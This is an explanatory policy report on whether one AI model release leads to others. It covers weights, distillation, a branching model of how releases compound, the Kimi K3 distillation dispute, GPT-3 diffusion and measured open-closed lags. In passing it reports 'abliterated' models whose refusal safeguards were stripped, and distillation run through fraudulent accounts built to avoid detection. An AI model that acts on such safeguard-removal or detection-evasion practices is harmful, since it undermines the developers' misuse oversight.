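# Beliefs that one AI release will set off others, and how they affect governance

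## What it means for one release to lead to others

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large language model whose trained parameters anyone may download. The company published a technical report and some of its training software alongside the model. In a statement that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 ran as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), it said it hoped these would help other people train their own next models.

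An AI release may affect what other developers build and release, as well as what people can do with the model. Some people expect the effect on other developers to be large. They think that once one developer releases a capability, others will acquire it, and each newcomer will make it easier for the next. This report calls that expectation the chain belief. It bears on how tightly governments should control releases, and it may have influenced how tightly they do. It is easy to confuse with the simpler observations that many people download a popular model and that rival laboratories often develop the same capability at about the same time.

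### Weights, open and closed models, distillation

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned, according to a CBS News guide. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight when the public can download its weights. Most open-weight releases are not fully open source because they leave out the training data and the training pipeline. They can also come with conditions. Under the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

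A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and customers send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, ban an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights are released. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Supporters of openness do not dispute this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies opposed to restrictions on open-weight models, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

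Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a "student" model that learns by imitating a more powerful "teacher". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make K3. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Distillation needs only a model's outputs, not its weights, so a closed model on sale to the public could in principle start a chain too. "Release" therefore has to cover both open and closed models.

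### A claim about what would otherwise have happened

Chain proliferation is spread in which one actor's acquisition or release of a capability causes further acquisitions, which cause more in turn. With three developers, A, B and C, the claim is that A's release makes B more likely to acquire the capability by a stated date, or leads B to acquire it sooner, and that B's acquisition then does the same for C. Both steps involve a comparison with an unobserved world in which A held the model back and everything else stayed the same. The counterfactual effect of the release is the difference between what spreads in the two worlds.

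In an invented example, B has a 40% chance of building the capability within two years if A holds back and a 70% chance if A releases. C has a 30% chance if B fails and a 50% chance if B succeeds, and A's release helps C only through B. A's release then raises C's chance from 38% to 44%. This 6-point gain is B's 30-point gain multiplied by the 20-point difference that B's success makes to C (0.3 × 0.2). A's release does affect C, but much less than it affects B.

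When a developer gets a capability matters as much as how likely it is to get it, because a determined and well-funded developer will probably succeed eventually. If A's release leads B to have the capability in 2027 instead of 2028, the release has added one holder as of the end of 2027 but none as of 2030. Two people can disagree about whether a release "caused proliferation" simply because they have different end dates in mind.

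"Proliferation" is usually used more loosely. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* defines it as the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leaks or theft. That definition is sensible for someone worried about misuse, but it covers any rapid spread, whether or not one holder led to the next.

Much of what people see after an open release is direct access, where people download the model and use it with no other developer involved. Even a million downloads of this kind would not be a case of one release leading to another. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users into four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to well-resourced actors with staff and computing comparable to a developer's own. They point out that one open release reaches every tier at once, with no way to admit some and exclude others.

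Releasing a model's weights gives direct access only to downloaders who have the hardware to run it. Everyone else has to wait for a hosting company to offer the model or for somebody to make a smaller version. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible, and estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, not counting servers. Moonshot AI's K3 is far bigger. Its weights alone should take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that AI models run on).

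That waiting blurs the boundary somewhat. Tse and colleagues describe a professional team that strips the safeguards out of an open-weight model and posts the result. Ordinary users, who could not have removed the safeguards themselves, then download it. The team links the original developer to these users by giving them a model of the same quality that refuses nothing, so this is a chain, although a short one that may well stop there. Such releases are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse.

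Parallel development, in which several actors reach a capability because of shared causes rather than each other's influence, can also look like a chain. As computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, more organisations can afford to train a model of a given quality each year, whether or not anyone has released one. The resulting sequence of announcements (one laboratory in March, another in May, three more by autumn) would look the same from outside as a chain. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound even when each release looks acceptable by itself, but this can happen equally well when no release has influenced another.

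### Three invented cases

A useful test is to remove one actor from the story and ask whose acquisition disappears or moves to a later date.

Suppose somebody leaks a laboratory's weights and ten thousand people copy them within a week. This is direct access on a large scale, with no chain among the copiers, because each would still have a copy if any one of the others had not taken part. The leaker is a link, because without the leak nobody outside the laboratory would have had the weights. Something close to this happened in 2023, when Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, according to the Centre for Future Generations, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. The people who first posted the files formed a link, but most of the much larger number who downloaded them afterwards did not.

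Suppose two laboratories finish comparable models in the same month. They bought the same generation of chips and read the same papers, and neither knew much about the other's work. Each would have finished on schedule without the other, so this is parallel development. But the release may depend on the rival even when the capability does not. A laboratory with a finished model may publish its weights because a competitor just did. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* reports that after K3 came out, a coalition of startups and founders wrote to US officials that "open distribution is now a competitive strategy". If the coalition is right, one open release can set off another even if neither developer gives the other technical help, and for everyone downstream the second release counts as a real effect of the first.

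In the last case, a laboratory publishes a training method, and a second laboratory that had been stuck uses it to finish a year earlier than it otherwise would have. This is one link of chain proliferation, and the chain grows only if the second laboratory's model or paper speeds up someone else's work in the same way. Moonshot in effect hopes its training software will create such links. Whether it does depends on how soon the software's users would have made the same progress without it, which can't be determined from download counts.

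In practice, a successor often has more than one parent. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca for under $600 by training LLaMA further on text from an OpenAI model, as the Centre for Future Generations also describes. That particular model would not have appeared if either parent had been missing, but crediting each parent with one whole successor would count Alpaca twice.

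### How many holders one release produces

The simplest mathematics comes from models of epidemics. Let R be the average number of further holders that each new holder causes. The original developer counts as one. It causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, those cause R³, and so on. If R is below 1 the terms shrink and the total settles at

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

R must count only the further holders that would not have emerged without the release. If four laboratories follow a release but three would have got there anyway within the period in question, the release caused one further holder. Downloaders are also not counted unless they cause further acquisitions, so a release with an R of zero can still do a great deal of good or harm through direct access.

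| R | Expected holders, counting the first | The same if R is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

The right-hand column shows why confident statements about long chains are unreliable: an error of 0.05 in R hardly changes the answer at the top of the table but doubles it at the bottom. (The slope of the formula is 1/(1 − R)², which is about 1.6 at R = 0.2 and 25 at R = 0.8.) Nobody can measure R for AI releases to within 0.05. Someone who thinks R is low can therefore say roughly how many holders to expect, while someone who thinks it is high can say little more than "several, perhaps dozens". At R = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, so the formula does not apply.

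These are averages, and a typical outcome can look different. If the number of further holders that each holder causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events, then at R = 0.8 about 45% of releases lead to no further holders. A few long chains raise the average to five. A single release is therefore weak evidence about R, whether it leads to no further holders or to a long chain of them.

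The formula also makes three assumptions that fit AI development poorly. The first is that holders are independent, so that no two of them get credit for the same successor, which Alpaca already contradicts. The second is that holders are alike, although a leading laboratory that publishes its methods in full probably helps others more than a follower that fine-tunes somebody else's model. If R were 0.8 for the first holder, 0.4 for those it causes, 0.2 for the next group and 0.1 after that, the total would be about 2.2 instead of 5. The third is that the supply of candidates is unlimited. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and each one that succeeds leaves fewer to follow. Once half the candidates have the capability, an R of 0.8 falls to about 0.4. If R describes the first holder, the last two corrections lower the total, so for frontier models the formula is better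 read as an upper bound than as a forecast. For cheap modifications, which thousands of people could make, the supply of candidates is much less of a constraint.

The total does not account for time. A chain of releases has the same total whether each link takes a month or three years, but the difference would matter a great deal to a government.

### Scale of response, and three separate questions

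Scale of response means both how far a government's intervention goes after a release and how many actors it covers. Interventions range from monitoring, through testing and conditions on release, to restriction or prohibition. Tse and colleagues offer a similar set of graded responses for developers. A model with broadly acceptable risk gets full release with documentation and monitoring, and a riskier one gets staged or restricted release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends release.

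One response can be more severe than another yet cover fewer developers, as the argument over K3 showed. The White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which GZERO Media describes as effectively cutting off US access without a licence. That would be severe, but it would affect only a few named companies. Amodei opposed a ban and proposed mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in every country. His proposal is milder for any one developer but covers far more of them, so calling either response "stronger" is confusing without saying whether that refers to severity or coverage.

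The chain belief raises three questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is whether releases do cause further acquisitions, and with what R over what period. The second is whether the belief, if true, would justify a larger response. It would not automatically do so, because a long chain makes allowing the first release more harmful, but control is less useful when a capability is about to spread anyway. The third is whether the belief has led governments to do more than they otherwise would have.

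A strong reaction to a release does not show that people expected it to lead to others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after K3 that sanctions were "on the table", but Thorbecke reports that his complaint was about theft through distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the alarm in Silicon Valley to a Chinese model that came near American performance at a fraction of the cost. A government could threaten sanctions on either ground without expecting K3 to lead to further releases.

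## How one release makes the next easier

A developer that wants to match a rival's model needs computing power, data, skilled staff and knowledge of how to train such a model. The rival's release may provide some of these, or only a reason to try. Whether a chain of releases continues depends largely on what the developer still has to find for itself.

### Modified copies of released weights

Anyone who receives released weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this as a way around the cost of computing, which otherwise keeps most organisations from having a leading model. To make a modified copy, the recipient needs hardware that can run the model, examples of the behaviour it wants and a small amount of further training. The Stanford team made Alpaca cheaply in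 this way.

A modified copy may refuse fewer requests, know more about tax law or fit on a smaller machine. It is seldom much more capable overall than the original, and making it does not teach anyone how to build the next model from scratch. If Meta or Moonshot stopped releasing weights, most of the people who modify them would have nothing new to modify. Modifying released models can therefore spread them to many more people, but hardly any of those people could continue the series of releases on their own.

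### Published methods, and what followed DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It published the weights, a paper on the training method and six smaller models distilled from R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in enough detail for others to try it. DeepSeek started from its own general-purpose model, V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The questions came from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the others in the group:

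advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0 (ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. Nobody has to write out worked solutions for the model to imitate, which removes a large expense. DeepSeek first used this method alone to produce a preliminary model, R1-Zero, whose accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then added more training stages to produce R1, partly because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages.

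A laboratory that reads the paper learns the training recipe, including the learning rate. It still needs a strong base model, a large stock of questions with checkable answers, and enough computing power to generate and score about 500 long answers at every step (16 for each of 32 questions, in DeepSeek's case).

The six smaller models are easier for users to run. DeepSeek made them by training existing open-weight models on R1's outputs. The versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters started from Alibaba's Qwen, so they build on Alibaba's release as much as on R1. Researchers adopted the smaller models quickly. *Enhancing Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (February 2025) used both R1 and the 32-billion-parameter version, and *ChatAD* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter one a year later. But running a model in an experiment is direct access and doesn't add another release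 to the chain.

Some later models built on R1. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a copy of R1 trained further to answer questions where the original followed Chinese censorship. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, also from 2025, started from Meta's Llama and was trained partly on R1's answers, which DeepSeek's licence allows. R1 1776 could not exist without R1, but Nvidia could probably have used another model's answers. The influence of R1's published method is harder to trace, because a laboratory can use it without saying so.

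Developers can adapt an earlier method and then publish tools that help others use it. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 uses an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones) adapted from an earlier design called DeltaNet, as SemiAnalysis explains. Moonshot then published its own fast software for running that mechanism. Anyone who adopts the software still has to do most of the work of building a comparable model. According to notes posted by an outside reader, the steps in K3's training included a four-stage programme for lengthening the text the model can handle, purpose-built tasks for reinforcement learning, and nine specialist models whose skills Moonshot distilled into the final one.

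### Distillation and the disputes of 2026

Distillation does not require the cooperation of the teacher model's developer. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, distinguishes authorised from adversarial uses. The recipient gets a set of the teacher's answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them. It has to supply a base model, computing power, prompts that draw out the skills it wants, and some way to access the teacher.

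The 2026 disputes are about access. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude, its main model, in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
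| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision, later Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, it is an unusually clear case of one company's release changing a competitor's behavior.

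The counts are evidence of collection, but they do not measure how much the collected material improved any model. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens. That is plenty for refining a model but a tiny fraction of what a developer needs to train a large one from scratch. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the model in question and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips.

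The argument intensified after Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building an internal platform to covertly distil Anthropic's Fable 5, with several routes of access that it could switch between to avoid detection. A screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude had already circulated. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 did so in a significant share of its responses. His analysis is better evidence than the screenshot, but neither shows how Claude's text got into the training data. A developer can buy such text through proxy accounts, but Claude's answers are also widespread on the public web.

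Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied by joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable 5 went public on 1 July. His count leaves out Fable 5's first launch on 9 June, but even five weeks is a short time to gather outputs, train a model of K3's size and launch it. Dir.bg's *Разследване* ("Investigation"), a Bulgarian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute making the same argument about timing. This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out help from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had complained about in February.

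Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, raised a different objection in the same report. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which itself takes enormous computing power. He is probably right about distillation that only copies a model's answers. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that laboratories used Claude to generate practice tasks. So a teacher model can still save work during reinforcement learning, even if the student model's developer has to pay for the computing.

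The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. He points out that K3's preliminary score on a general capabilities index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is weaker evidence of a small effect if earlier Chinese models were also trained through distillation, because the trend would then already include whatever help distillation gives.

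The Chinese government rejected the accusations and called them a double standard. Its Ministry of Commerce said that US officials had no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). Nvidia did so with R1, though with authorisation. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, according to Dir.bg. On 30 September, OpenAI added its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

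Much of this argument is about whether distillation is theft, but settling that would not show whether one release made the next easier, because a transfer's legality does not determine how much it helps a rival. That depends on how much later, or how much weaker, K3 would have been without Claude. The White House's own position allows for a fairly modest effect. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports an April memo in which Kratsios said that foreign actors who extract American models' capabilities cannot reproduce them in full.

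### Proof that it can be done

A release can help even a rival that never uses the model, because it shows that an expensive approach works. The rival learns where to spend its money but has to supply everything else.

The best-studied example is GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, examined how similar models spread and wrote detailed case studies of nine of them. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it had the same general design and its training used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, but its publications showed that a much larger version of a familiar design, trained with far more computing, would perform much better.

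Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at Google and DeepMind by about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He based this partly on an estimate of how much earlier than expected GPT-3 had arrived and partly on what researchers told him. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", although DeepMind had already begun work on larger models. A researcher at another laboratory thought it had moved others forward by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier could not separate the effect of the published paper from the effects of inside knowledge or the excitement that followed, and he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans at the time. Some speed-up seems likely, but the interval includes both minor effects and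 ones large enough to matter a great deal.

OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and published it without the usual blog post. For about six weeks, searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter, some of them showing it writing working software. So a closed model that people can try may draw more attention to a capability than a technical paper does, even though the paper is more useful to someone trying to build it.

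### Pressure to answer a rival

When a developer releases a model in response to a rival's release, the rival's release has given it only a reason to act, so the developer must already have a finished or nearly finished model.

Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba, which is also an investor in Moonshot, introduced a preview of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release its weights. Training a model of that size takes longer than three days, so K3's launch can't have prompted the training. It could have changed the date of the announcement or the decision to release the weights, but it may have changed neither. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says one reason for smaller developers to open their models is that wide adoption gives them influence even when they lack the hardware to serve every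 user themselves. That reason doesn't depend on any particular rival's release, so a company that has it might well have released its weights anyway.

### Cottier's diffusion cascade

Cottier also introduced the term "diffusion cascade" for the faster spread of a model that results when other people publish things useful for making such a model, which Cottier calls artifacts. At the start, the model is closed and only one actor has it, and no other actor has both the full knowledge and the resources to reproduce it. The artifacts fill in the missing knowledge and resources. A diffusion cascade is different from chain proliferation, although the terms sound alike.

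He rated the artifacts from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up diffusion in practice. Open-source software for training large models got a 5, and the details that accumulate across many research papers got a 4. Smaller open models and open datasets each got a 3. A smaller model shows exactly how a design works, but someone who wants the large version generally has to train it from scratch.

In a diffusion cascade, published artifacts help others build a model. The people who publish them need not have the model's capability themselves, unlike in chain proliferation, where a capability spreads from one holder to the next. For example, the chip company Nvidia first published Megatron-LM, its code for training large models across many processors, in September 2019, eight months before GPT-3 was announced. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, said that a high-school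 student could do the same with this code and enough money.

Megatron-LM later supplied a significant part of the code for Meta's OPT-175B, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, BLOOM (from the BigScience research collaboration) and GPT-NeoX-20B (from the volunteer group EleutherAI). All of them could still have used the original Megatron-LM if OpenAI had never announced GPT-3. Its contribution is therefore part of the cascade and should not count towards GPT-3's R, the average number of further holders that each holder causes.

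The two processes can overlap, because a developer that has a capability may also publish artifacts. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, and in 2021 a team working on Megatron-LM spent time filling that gap and published the results. If OpenAI had released its software, that release would have been part of a diffusion cascade and possibly also a link in a chain. A developer that withholds only its weights does not stop a cascade, because others can still publish the rest.

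Some projects also received computing, which publications can't supply. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, let EleutherAI train GPT-NeoX-20B on it for free. French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million worth of computing to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. Cottier thought such help had so far let smaller groups only match what the leading groups could do in 2020.

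### Where chains break

Computing was the largest obstacle in Cottier's cases. Each successful GPT-3-like project needed roughly $1–10 million worth of computing, which he estimated made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries (90% interval 64% to 98%). EleutherAI had the published papers and Megatron-LM but failed to reproduce GPT-3 because it could not get enough processors. The model it finished, GPT-NeoX-20B, is much smaller.

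The sums are far larger now, and well-funded companies still face the same obstacle. Chan says Chinese laboratories talk about their shortage of computing "all the time". Moonshot had to suspend new registrations within days of K3's launch because it could not serve the demand. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, which would make it a poor substitute for them. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using more of them in Thailand, which, if true, suggests that it needed the chips as well as Claude's answers.

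A well-funded newcomer also can't immediately hire the staff it needs. In Cottier's cases, the laboratories that succeeded all had teams of ten or more, except perhaps the one behind BLOOM, which drew on many outside volunteers. Engineers who could keep a training run going across many processors were scarce. A newcomer can learn what such a team did from a published method, but learns less about how to recover when a run fails halfway.

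Developers have also become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect unpublished methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies, and independent discovery by other laboratories. Of these, only leaks and employee moves pass one developer's work on to another.

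Even a delay in publishing can interrupt a chain of releases for a while. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, 12 months after training finished, and Cottier estimated that it could have published nine months sooner. Until then, the paper could not help anyone outside the company, although rumours may have.

### Cheaper training and spread without a chain

A capability can reach one developer after another even if all these mechanisms fail, because training gets cheaper. In 2017, training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz and colleagues, who attribute falling costs to cheaper computing and to algorithms that need less of it.

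They express the relationship as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, p is the resulting model's performance, and f is how efficiently money turns into performance at a given time. As f improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount can reach a higher level (the performance effect).

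Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. A company with $100 million can have it now, one with $25 million in two years, and a group with $1 million in a little under seven. None of them learns from the others or uses anything the others release, so this is parallel development, and each release has no counterfactual effect. The basic model of Pilz and colleagues excludes such influence by assuming that actors use only models they have trained themselves.

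Because of the performance effect, the leader can stay ahead while this goes on. After two years, the first company's $100 million buys what would have cost $400 million at the start. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap. Smaller developers catch up only where better performance stops being useful. This happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

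The access effect depends on releases more than the example suggests. When DeepSeek publishes a cheaper way to train a reasoning model, its decision is partly responsible for the lower cost to everyone else. If the largest models become good at improving algorithms, their growth could also reduce the computing that everyone else needs, which Kembery (2024) calls a slipstream effect in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. But cheaper chips would have arrived whether or not DeepSeek published anything. A record of falling training costs combines both kinds of savings, so it cannot by itself show how much of the later spread any one release caused.

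## How quickly open-weight models have followed closed ones

The lag is the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that performs comparably. Cheaper training and help from rivals both shorten it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about seven. Much of the difference comes from which test each group used and how it calculated the lag.

### How to measure a lag

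To calculate a lag, researchers choose a test, find the oldest closed model that did at least as well on it as the open-weight one, and subtract the release dates. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the first date on which any closed model reached the same score. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several hard benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag is therefore the age of the level that GLM-5.2 reached, and it does not predict when an open model will reach 60.

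The measured lag also depends on when the count stops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and on this index it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. The 64 days measure how quickly Moonshot followed, while the 93 days measure how old the best downloadable capability was in early December. The second lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it is usually longer.

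A developer may also offer a model through its own service before it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. Raschka's 95-day lag for K3 runs to the publication of the weights, and counting to the launch would give 84 days. The launch date is better for judging how fast Moonshot worked, and the publication date is better for judging when other people could run K3 themselves.

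Finally, estimates of the lag depend on which closed models they count. Raschka includes only those that the public could use, and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, out of general release. Including unreleased models can lengthen the lag.

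### Epoch AI's general estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. The average gap was about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's estimates for 1 January to 28 May 2026 were averages of four months and 8 points.

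For its second estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the best model at the time was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and recalculated the index. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

That rule is generous, because a model that came out behind in 94 of every 100 resamples would still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The four-month figure is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a best guess.

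The 8-point gap also suggests that four months is a low estimate of the lag. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That would be too high an estimate, because other companies' closed models improved faster than OpenAI's for part of the period. But someone who hears "four months behind" may imagine a smaller difference in ability than the one Epoch measured.

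Epoch gives two further reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models.

### One model, five lags

GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, is a good example of how much the test matters, because several groups examined it within weeks. Two were government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

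| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber evaluations (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
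| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

CAISI used its own sets of evaluations for both results, and got lags of four and six months for the same model. The two composite measures of general ability also differ, giving lags of 3.4 and six months, and neither is obviously the right one. Someone worried about cyberattacks has good reason to prefer the cyber tests, but even those give lags ranging from four months to almost seven.

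### The AI Security Institute's cyber study

The most detailed public study is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner, and 8 for an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models four months older at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

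The simulated networks tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to compromise, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, each with up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it came out.

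AISI concluded from these results that recent open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It had earlier found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated networks must exceed seven months.

AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts, so success there does not mean success against a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the results to anything other than cyber capability.

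The study also came too early to show whether open models could match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Researchers can measure the lag in months only for levels that open models have already reached, so the measured lag does not reflect a sudden jump by closed models at first. It increases later if open models take unusually long to reach the new level.

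### Later cyber measurements

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cyber version of the index, above GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Epoch concluded that open-weight models were six to seven months behind, but cautioned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

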